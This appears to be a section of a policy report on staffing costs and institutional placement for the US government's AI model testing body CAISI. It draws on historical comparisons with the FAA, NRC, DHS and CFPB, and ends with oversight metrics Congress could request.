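All the inputs here are illustrative. Suppose developers release 20 models a year that need testing, and CAISI tests each for four risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and loss of control. If each test takes 12 person-weeks, CAISI needs 960 person-weeks a year, or about 22 people working 44 weeks each. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, or 1.8 times a top-grade salary, so the staff would cost about $7.6 million a year.

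Other costs would push that above CAISI's $10 million appropriation. IFP adds 10 percent for other overheads, then 10 percent for outside contractors and 8 percent for computing, which brings the total to $9.9 million. Adding one support employee for every six to ten technical staff raises it to between $10.9 million and $11.6 million, and none of that would pay for designing new tests or writing standards.

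The next table changes the inputs and counts only the cost of technical staff.

| Illustrative case | Person-weeks | Staff | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 960 | 22 | $7.6 million |
| 40 releases | 1,920 | 44 | $15.3 million |
| 6 risk areas | 1,440 | 33 | $11.5 million |
| 6 person-weeks per test | 480 | 11 | $3.8 million |
| 30 working weeks, because new staff are training or awaiting clearance | 960 | 32 | $11.2 million |
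| $500,000 per person | 960 | 22 | $10.9 million |
| 40 releases, 6 risk areas and $500,000 per person | 2,880 | 65 | $32.7 million |

The cost depends partly on the host. A weapons laboratory might need fewer weeks to test a model for nuclear risks because its staff already know the answers, but it would probably cost more per person. A regulator that can demand access to internal models would have more models to test. Under a system of licensed evaluators, developers would pay for much of the work and the government would check a sample. A new agency would also need lawyers, payroll staff and a building, which NIST already has.

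Automation could shorten the tests, whichever institution runs them. Testers spend much of their time reading transcripts, and AI agents can do a lot of that reading. Someone still has to check the agents' work, particularly if the agents come from the company whose model is being tested.

The yearly average also understates the staff needed in the busiest weeks. Testing one model takes 48 person-weeks, so if three developers launch models in the same month, testing them all would take 144. A staff of 22 would need about six and a half weeks, which is longer than the 30 days of early access in the June executive order. Finishing within four weeks would take 36 people. A body with no spare staff would have to choose which model to test properly.

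IFP's plan for a fully equipped CAISI suggests that starting such a body is cheap. It allots $13.7 million to monitoring the field and running evaluations, and another $24.6 million to developing evaluations and standards. Under the plan, CAISI could hire many engineers early to build tests, then move them to running those tests. That seems sensible, although tests on public topics go out of date quickly as models improve.

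### How quickly earlier agencies opened

Congress has created safety and consumer agencies at very different speeds.

| Body | Law signed | Opened | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | August 23, 1958 | December 31, 1958 | 130 |
| NRC | October 11, 1974 | January 19, 1975 | 100 |
| Department of Homeland Security | November 25, 2002 | January 24, 2003; most agencies joined on March 1 | 60; 96 |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | July 21, 2010 | July 21, 2011 | 365 |

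The FAA and the NRC opened quickly because they inherited working organisations. The FAA took over the Civil Aeronautics Administration, which already certified aircraft and ran air traffic control. The FAA's first head, Elwood Quesada, had been President Eisenhower's aviation adviser. The NRC took over the AEC's licensing staff, and the AEC's rules stayed in force until the new commission changed them, so reactor inspectors' jobs changed little at first.

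The consumer bureau had a harder task because it had to combine work from seven agencies, hire many of its own staff and take on powers that no federal agency had held before. It had a year between the law and its opening to do this, but it still opened without a director because Republican senators objected to its structure. It couldn't use some of its new powers over companies that weren't banks until President Obama appointed a director without the Senate's approval in January 2012. It issued its first major new rule, on sending money abroad, that month, about 18 months after the law was signed.

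Homeland Security opened fastest and took longest to work properly. It combined 22 agencies that had more than 170,000 employees and incompatible computer and accounting systems. The Government Accountability Office put the merger on its list of high-risk programmes in January 2003, the month the department opened, and the department didn't get a clean audit opinion on all its financial statements until 2013. An AI agency would be much smaller, but it could have the same trouble if Congress assembled it from parts of CAISI, the NSA and the Energy Department, each with its own classified network.

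The FRONTIER Act's 180 days for its first rules looks too short for an office that starts from nothing. The FAA and the NRC were operating within that time, but they had inherited their rules. The consumer bureau is a closer comparison because it had to write new rules for activities that federal law had barely covered. An AI office would also have to find a head, publish a draft, give companies and the public perhaps 60 days to comment, and review the comments.

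Without a short deadline, an agency may take years to issue rules. Congress could ask for temporary rules within 180 days of the office's opening, based on developers' published safety plans and existing state laws, and final rules within two years. The state laws should stay in force until the temporary rules take effect, so that a missed deadline doesn't leave developers without any rules.

### Building the team first and moving it later

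A government can avoid a slow start by building the testing team inside an existing host and moving it to a new agency once the team is working. The FAA came about in roughly this way. Federal aviation regulation began in the Commerce Department in 1926, and the FAA absorbed that department's Civil Aeronautics Administration in 1958.

CAISI is the obvious team to start with, because Congress could fund 40 or 50 technical staff there now and decide later whether the agency around them should be a commission or have a single head. The laboratory the Federation proposes would also start small, as a prototype, but it would take longer to set up. The Federation notes that Homeland Security created its first FFRDC in April 2004, 17 months after the law that allowed it.

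The staged route works only if the team moves as a whole. The law should transfer its staff, budget, agreements with developers, private test questions and secure computers together. Staff should keep their pay, and any special pay authority should belong to the team rather than to NIST. Their clearances should move with them, since even a few months without access to classified material would stop the weapons tests. FEMA's experience inside the Department of Homeland Security is a good reason to write these terms into the law.

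The main risk is that the transfer never happens. NIST may not want to give up a prominent programme, and the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, may not want another committee to take it over. Congress could easily commission a study of whether to move CAISI, like the one in the AI Security and Innovation Act, and then ignore it. It could instead set a date, perhaps three years away, on which CAISI becomes a separate agency unless Congress votes to keep it at NIST, so that legislators who preferred the old arrangement would have to argue for it.

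If the transfer date were fixed, some researchers would leave rather than wait through an uncertain move, and the date might fall under a president who wanted to use the reorganisation to replace the staff. It would be safer to require that the new agency have a confirmed head, a budget and a secure building before anyone transfers, and to give the administration a firm deadline for providing them.

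The Commerce Secretary could hold emergency powers from the start, without waiting for the move, and use CAISI's tests as evidence. The team would stay out of enforcement.

### Signs that a placement is failing

Congress shouldn't wait for a disaster to find out that it chose the wrong host. It could ask the body for a few figures every three months:

- How many technical posts have money behind them, and how many have someone in them? A body that still can't fill a quarter of its posts after a year probably has a serious problem.
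- How many days before or after each model's release did officials get the test results? A report that regularly arrives after the launch is useful for research but can't inform a decision about the launch.
- How many reports has the body finished, and how many has it published? A regular count would have alerted Congress sooner to the pause in CAISI's reports.
- How often has a developer refused access, shortened it or supplied a weaker version of the model? Testers may be reluctant to complain publicly about a company they depend on, so they should be able to tell Congress in confidence.

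The figures need interpretation. A high vacancy rate might come from a government-wide hiring freeze, and late tests might mean developers are releasing more models than expected. CAISI's agreements with five large developers suggest access has been one of its strengths, but outsiders can't tell how early it receives the models or how complete they are.

The remedy should depend on the cause of the problem. If researchers leave over pay, a new agency under the same salary cap will lose them too, so Congress should raise the cap first. If developers refuse access, Congress can leave CAISI where it is and give it a legal right to test. The case for a new host is stronger when the current one keeps taking the team's money or staff for other work, or when its head repeatedly holds back results that the testers consider safe to publish.
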